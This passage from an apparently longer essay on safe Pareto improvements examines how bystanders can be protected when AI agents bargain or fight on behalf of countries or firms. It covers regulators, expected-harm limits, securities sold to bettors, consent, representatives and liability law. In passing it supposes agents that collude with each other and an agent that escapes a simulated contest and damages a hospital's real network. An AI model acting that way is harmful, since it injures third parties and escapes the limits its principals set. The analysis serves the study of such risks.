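An outsider-inclusive SPI must not leave any listed outsider worse off in any outcome. Checking this requires knowing which new outcome replaces each old one and whether each outsider prefers it. The check doesn't depend on how likely the outcomes are, so Aliceland and Bobbesia couldn't get militias approved by claiming they would hardly ever use them.

The countries could write this condition into their contracts, but neither would lose anything if both ignored it, so someone else has to enforce it. For example, a court could refuse to uphold contracts that don't meet the condition. If the parties are firms, the company that runs the platform where their agents trade could do the same.

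The condition compares outcomes within a single dispute, so it doesn't account for harm from any extra disputes or from threats redirected to someone who wasn't listed, such as a shopkeeper.

### Letting a regulator choose the game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's later framework separates the agents who play from the principal who chooses their game. That principal can rank outcomes by any standard, and may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Game Y is a safe improvement on game X if

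outcome of Y ⪰ outcome of X

in every case that fits the assumptions about how the agents play, where ⪰ means "ranks at least as high as". This suits a regulator, who could rank outcomes by how much they harm bystanders and would not need to predict how the agents will bargain.

The assumptions can be quite loose. Suppose two firms each have an AI agent that prepares for either a simulated contest or real attacks. Each firm gets 8 if both agents prepare for the simulation and 7 if both prepare for attacks. If the agents prepare for different things, the firm whose agent prepared for the simulation gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each agent wants to match the other, so either kind of preparation could become the norm. The payoffs come from an abstract example by Oesterheld and Conitzer, and the story is added here.

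Now a regulator pays 1 to any firm whose agent prepares for the simulation. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that if a change to a game like this only makes one move more attractive, an agent that would have chosen that move still will. An agent that would have chosen the other move may switch.

The payment's safety for bystanders depends on how they fare when only one agent stops attacking. If they lose 10 when both agents attack, 4 when only one does and nothing when neither does, every possible switch helps them. But if an attack on an unprepared rival spreads more damage, they might lose 15 when only one agent attacks. The payment would then not be a safe improvement, because it might persuade just one agent to switch and so raise their loss from 10 to 15.

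The regulator needs to know how each outcome affects bystanders and have enough authority to make the agents play the chosen game. Two countries have no such authority above them. Even where one exists, agents could take their dispute somewhere it can't reach.

The calculation may also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one game safely improves on another is co-NP-complete in general, so probably no efficient method works for every set of assumptions. Under natural assumptions such as those above, however, one can find every safe improvement efficiently by applying a few simple rules for chaining comparisons together.

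### A limit on expected harm

A regulator could instead allow some harm but limit the average. If each country demands the desert with probability p, the inhabitants' expected loss is

8p + 4p² with militias, and

2p + 8p² with armies.

At p = 1/4 these come to 2.25 and 1. Suppose the regulator sets a limit of 1, and each country says it will demand the desert only 10% of the time. The expected loss from militias is then 0.84, so the countries meet the limit. If they really make demands a quarter of the time, the expected loss is 2.25, more than twice the limit. If they are telling the truth, the expected loss from armies would have been only 0.28, so the fixed limit has allowed them to triple the expected harm by using militias.

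This protection therefore depends on probabilities that SPIs are designed to work without. A regulator could estimate these probabilities from records of past disputes, which is more realistic for trading agents with thousands of disputes than for countries with one.

An annual limit has an advantage over checking each outcome, because it also restricts how often conflict happens. With a limit of 10 a year, the countries could have ten disputes in which they send armies, or 26 in which they send only leaders. But an average can hide the risk of a disaster, because a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. A village could be wiped out even if the average is low.

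### Token games and leftover value

Compensation could in principle make a harmful arrangement acceptable, but Aliceland and Bobbesia wouldn't gain enough from militias to compensate the inhabitants. Militias do the inhabitants an extra 1.25 of harm on average and gain the two countries only 0.25 between them. The countries would first need an arrangement that creates more value.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study several of these. They start from token games, like the seaway contest above, in which the players' written moves (tokens) determine their real actions. As in that contest, the new payoffs must be a rescaling of the old ones.

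Sometimes this works only if a player can also destroy value. In one example, the players could replace an outcome that gives Player 1 a payoff of 4 and Player 2 a payoff of 0 with one that gives them 5 each. But the rest of the game leaves no room to raise Player 2's payoffs in proportion, so they have to stay the same. Player 2 therefore commits to destroying its 5, and only Player 1 gains. Player 2 could help bystanders by giving them the 5 instead, provided it doesn't care what happens to them.

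Payments between players help much more often. In a lopsided version of Chicken, if only one player dares, the darer gets 6 if it is Player 1 or 5 if it is Player 2, and the player who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Suppose both tokens are "swerve". Player 1 could actually dare while Player 2 swerves, then pay Player 2 two units, leaving Player 1 with 4 and Player 2 with 3. But Player 1's payoffs also have to rise in proportion, and the best available scale raises a payoff of 3 only to 3.6. The remaining 0.4 has to be wasted or go to somebody else.

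The players can't simply give it to a cause they like. If they value what it does there, their incentives change just as if they had kept it.

### Selling a bet on the outcome

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to sell the leftover value in advance, for a fixed price, to the outside bettor. She buys a security, a contract that pays its holder when the token outcome is bad.

The example is the ordinary Chicken game described earlier, without the extra option of a large concession. The players' payoffs add up to 6 unless both dare, in which case each gets −9, for a total of −18. Whatever the tokens show, the players actually do something worth 6 in total, such as both swerving. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff from the actions shown on the tokens. If both tokens show "dare", the holder of the security receives the remaining 6 − (−18) = 24. Otherwise the holder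 receives nothing.

If each player dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the security is worth 24/36 = 2/3. If the bettor pays that much, each player gets 1/3 whatever happens. Their combined average payoff rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game allows.

The sale must not affect how the players play. They therefore can't make other commitments before it, because they could raise the price by committing to dare more often. The bettor must have no other contact with the players. The price reveals how likely the bettor thinks a clash is, and the players must not learn this, so a third party can hold the money until the game is over.

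In 35 cases out of 36, the bettor pays 2/3 and receives nothing. If we count her as a protected outsider, the arrangement fails the no-harm test in all of those cases. But unlike a villager in the desert, she could have declined the deal, so it makes sense to accept her consent in place of the no-harm test and to apply the test to the villager.

### Paying the people in the desert

Harmed bystanders can also receive the leftover value, as long as the players don't care about them. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia have armies and militias available but agree to use neither. Instead, each writes "demand" or "refrain" on paper. Both then stay out of the desert, which is worth 1 to each of them, and make payments to match the result of the original game.

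| Tokens | What the countries pay | Aliceland, Bobbesia | Value of the security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | Each pays 4 to the holders of the security | −3, −3 | 8 |
| Only Aliceland demands | Bobbesia pays Aliceland 1 | 2, 0 | 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | Aliceland pays Bobbesia 1 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| Neither demands | Nothing | 1, 1 | 0 |

Both tokens read "demand" one time in 16, so the security is worth 8/16 = 0.5. The countries give half of it to the inhabitants and sell the other half to a bettor for 0.25. Each country gains 0.125, the same as it would gain from militias. The inhabitants no longer lose anything to war or annexation, and their half of the security is worth 0.25 on average, so their payoff rises from −1 to +0.25.

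| Arrangement | Each country | Inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Armies | 0.75 | −1 |
| Militias | 0.875 | −2.25 |
| Leaders only | 1 | −0.375 |
| Tokens, whole security sold | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens, half the security given to inhabitants | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The inhabitants also do at least as well in each outcome. They get 4 instead of −10 when both tokens are "demand", 0 instead of −1 when only one is, and still 0 when neither is. Even if the countries sell the whole security and give the inhabitants nothing, the inhabitants do better than with leaders only, and the countries do just as well.

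This protection is partly luck, because the countries' combined payoff would be the same if one of them always annexed the desert, which would lower the inhabitants' payoff by 1 each time. The contract must therefore require both countries to stay out.

If sole control were worth 3 instead of 2, annexation would give the countries the highest total, and the inhabitants would lose 1 even when both tokens read "refrain". The security would then pay 3 − 2 = 1, which the countries could give to the inhabitants to cover their loss.

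The scheme relies on several strong conditions. Paying 4 must hurt a country exactly as much as losing 4 in a war, and the money must be worth 4 to the inhabitants. If paying hurt only half as much, a clash of tokens would be worth −1 to each country instead of −3, and each would make a demand half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

The bettor also has to pay the security's full expected value. If she pays half, each country gains only 0.0625, although the inhabitants still get their share. If nobody buys it, the countries do no better than they would with armies and have little reason to take part.

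The inhabitants must not be able to influence the tokens, because their half of the security pays them 4 if both tokens show "demand", which gives them a reason to provoke a clash. The countries must also be indifferent to the inhabitants. If each country valued the inhabitants' money at a quarter of its own, a clash would be worth −2 to each country instead of −3, and each would demand a third of the time. The scheme therefore works best for people the bargainers care nothing about, who may also be those who most need protection.

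A small change removes these last two conditions. The countries could sell the whole security for 0.5 and promise the inhabitants half the price, whatever the tokens are. The inhabitants would receive 0.25 every time instead of 4 one time in 16, and would have no reason to want a clash. It also would not matter if the countries cared about them, because the payment would no longer depend on the countries' moves. But the inhabitants would bear part of the loss if the bettor underpaid.

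After a clash of tokens, each country would rather keep its money, so somebody has to make them pay. Each could deposit 4 beforehand with an institution that both trust. That might be easy for two firms' AI agents, but it is much harder for countries that might otherwise go to war.

### Consent and representation

Outsiders could also protect themselves if bargainers needed their permission. Nobody else would have to estimate their losses, since outsiders could judge those for themselves. But they would have to know that the arrangement exists and understand it well enough to refuse.

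The inhabitants also need a tolerable alternative. If the countries say "accept militias or we will send armies", the inhabitants' agreement means little. This is the problem of baselines again, because refusal could leave them with a war or with no dispute. Consent protects them as it protects the bettor only if refusing would leave them as they were before the dispute.

Thousands of people can't all negotiate, so they may need a representative, which could be an AI agent. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose a similar arrangement for copyright, in which agents negotiate for creators over credit, payment and access to their work. They count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies as of April 2026. Their examples mostly involve big publishers and record companies, and they note a concern that the current rules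 leave individual creators out.

Agents could make bargaining cheap enough for individuals to take part. The employees at Bob's shop, who can't afford a lawyer for every dispute, might be able to afford an agent that watches for agreements affecting their hours. But Jurcys and Fenwick warn that such agents may fail to coordinate, conflict with each other or collude. They therefore want human institutions to supervise the agents through legal rules and technical controls that apply before and after a deal.

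A representative can also make outsiders easier to threaten. Suppose the employees' agent can accept lower pay on their behalf. Alice could then threaten the employees directly, which would have been pointless when nobody could make concessions for them. An agent that can inspect and object to agreements, but can't make concessions, would be a less attractive target. It would also be less able to negotiate compensation.

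The representative might not be loyal, either. The bargainers could choose a representative who favors them, or pay the desert's representative to approve militias. The inhabitants would need some way to appoint and dismiss their own representative. Future people can't do this, and the inhabitants may not be able to either if one of the countries controls their government.

### Making someone pay for the harm

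Liability applies after someone is hurt, although the prospect of paying damages can change what principals do beforehand. A victim has to show who caused the harm and how much it cost, and a court has to make that person or company pay. This works poorly when many people each lose a little, such as customers who each overpay by $2, or when the responsible principal is anonymous or bankrupt.

In the United States, it's often unclear who would have to pay for harm an AI agent causes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on this problem. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Either the company that built the model or the business that used it could be blamed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that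 would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also found essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, which makes these gaps more important. Two proposals in Congress would fill some of them. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. That difference could matter because, as Hawthorne explains in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, negligence law may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

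A state bill spells out a similar idea in more detail. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), introduced in February, would make developers liable, however careful they were, if their AI system injured someone by doing something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human did it. This would apply only if no user, or intermediary that modified the system, intended that conduct or caused it through negligence. A developer could avoid liability if the system had met the standard of care expected of humans doing the same job, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

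The bill covers injuries to anyone. An earlier version from the Rhode Island General Assembly (2025) referred specifically to injuries to a "non-user". The sponsors want to cover accidental harm that the user never intended, according to What's Up Newp, a local news site.

Applied to the examples in earlier sections, the 2026 bill would probably protect some outsiders and not others.

| What happens | Would the developer be liable under the bill? |
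|---|---|
| An agent leaves a simulated contest and damages a hospital's real network | Probably, unless a user's carelessness let it out |
| Two sellers tell their agents to charge customers $8 | No, because the sellers intended it |
| Bob's agent resists threats, so Alice threatens his neighbor | No, because a human may also refuse to give in |
| Alice burns money, and a publisher loses a sale | No, because burning her own money does the publisher no legal wrong |

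In the second case, the sellers themselves might be liable under competition law. In the third, the neighbor would have a claim against Alice but not against Bob or his developer, so liability offers no remedy for Bob's part in moving the threat.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objects that a model's original developer can see little or nothing of how others use the model and has little control over that use. This is a good reason to hold principals liable as well. A developer can make its agent less likely to attack a hospital, but only the principals decide whether to use cyberattacks in their disputes.

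Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology trade group TechNet, argues less convincingly that liability regardless of care would remove the incentive to invest in safety. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million to reduce the expected harm from its agents from $5 million to $3 million. If it has to pay for the harm whether or not it took care, the spending saves it $1 million overall. The human standard of care in the Rhode Island bill would also reward developers for making their systems safer.

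Liability can backfire if it covers surrogate conflict but not ordinary conflict. Suppose a court could make Aliceland and Bobbesia pay for the inhabitants' losses under a new arrangement, but not for losses caused by armies. Using militias would gain the countries 0.25 but cost them 2.25 in damages, so they would rightly reject it. Sending leaders would gain them 0.5 and cost 0.375, so they would still do it. But they would also reject an arrangement that gained them 0.25 between them and halved the inhabitants' average losses from 1 to 0.5, because they would have to pay 0.5 in damages. They would keep their armies, and the inhabitants would lose 1 instead of 0.5. To avoid this, the court would have to charge for both kinds of harm, or only for harm beyond what the armies would have done.

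Research on civil war suggests that penalties for harming civilians can work better than balancing the power of the two sides. *Penalizing Atrocities* (2022) uses a game-theoretic model to compare two ways foreign governments might have intervened in Syria, where the war killed more than 400,000 civilians. One is to increase the penalties for killing civilians and reduce the benefits. The other is to create a balance of power, so that both sides realize they can't win and have to negotiate.

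In the model, creating a balance makes the government commit more atrocities and prolongs the war. Penalties make war more likely but can still reduce the expected level of atrocities. For example, if a penalty raised the chance of war from 50% to 60% but halved the deaths in a war from 100,000 to 50,000, expected deaths would fall from 50,000 to 30,000. The model fits the war in Syria, where US aid to rebels failed to produce a settlement, while threats and limited strikes deterred the use of chemical weapons, but one war can't test the model thoroughly.

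This is a reason to penalize AI agents for harming bystanders instead of hoping that evenly matched agents will leave them alone. A penalty also doesn't need the bargainers' agreement, but someone has to be strong enough to impose it.

### When protection makes agreement harder

The main objection to these protections is that they could prevent an arrangement from being reached. Each additional person with a veto or a claim to compensation gives the bargainers one more thing to disagree about. Outsiders may also lose the most if talks fail, as people living in a desert do when two armies fight over it.

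How much this matters depends on what the bargainers would do without the protection. Let a₀ be the chance that they agree on an unprotected arrangement and a₁ the chance that they agree on a protected one. If outsiders lose d without any arrangement, x under the unprotected one and y under the protected one, they are better off insisting on protection when

a₁ × (d − y) > a₀ × (d − x).

Suppose the unprotected arrangement is to send leaders, and the protected one gives the inhabitants half the security. Then d = 1, x = 0.375 and y = −0.25, which is negative because the inhabitants gain. The inequality becomes 1.25a₁ > 0.625a₀, so the inhabitants should insist on protection unless insisting would cut the chance of agreement by more than half. If the unprotected arrangement is to use militias, x is 2.25 and the right-hand side is negative. The inhabitants would then be better off insisting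 even if that guaranteed that talks would fail.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld provide the closest evidence on how much harder agreement becomes. They looked for SPIs in 350,000 randomly generated two-player games. Token games without payments allowed an SPI in 9% of the games, and adding payments raised this to 46%. But when both players could gain, they preferred different SPIs in about 39% of cases without payments and 63% with them. Payments also reduced how much of its best possible gain a player could get under the other player's favorite SPI.

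This suggests that compensation would create many more opportunities for agreement but also more to argue about. The games all have two players, so they don't show what happens when a third party joins the talks. They also don't show how often talks would fail, because the experiment measured how far the players' interests diverged, not how they would bargain.

Some protections avoid the problem because nobody has to negotiate them. A regulator could approve a few standard arrangements in advance, and agents in a dispute would choose one without consulting each outsider. The desert's inhabitants make no moves in the game, so the countries don't need their agreement, but they do need accurate information about them.

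The bargainers could also agree on a fallback before they discuss compensation. If the fallback is to send leaders, the inhabitants lose 0.375 instead of 1 when bargaining breaks down. If the fallback is instead for both countries to stay out of the desert and sell the whole security, the countries would get the same amount and the inhabitants would lose nothing. Each country would then get 1 from the fallback and only 0.875 from giving the inhabitants half the security, so it would have little reason to offer them anything more.
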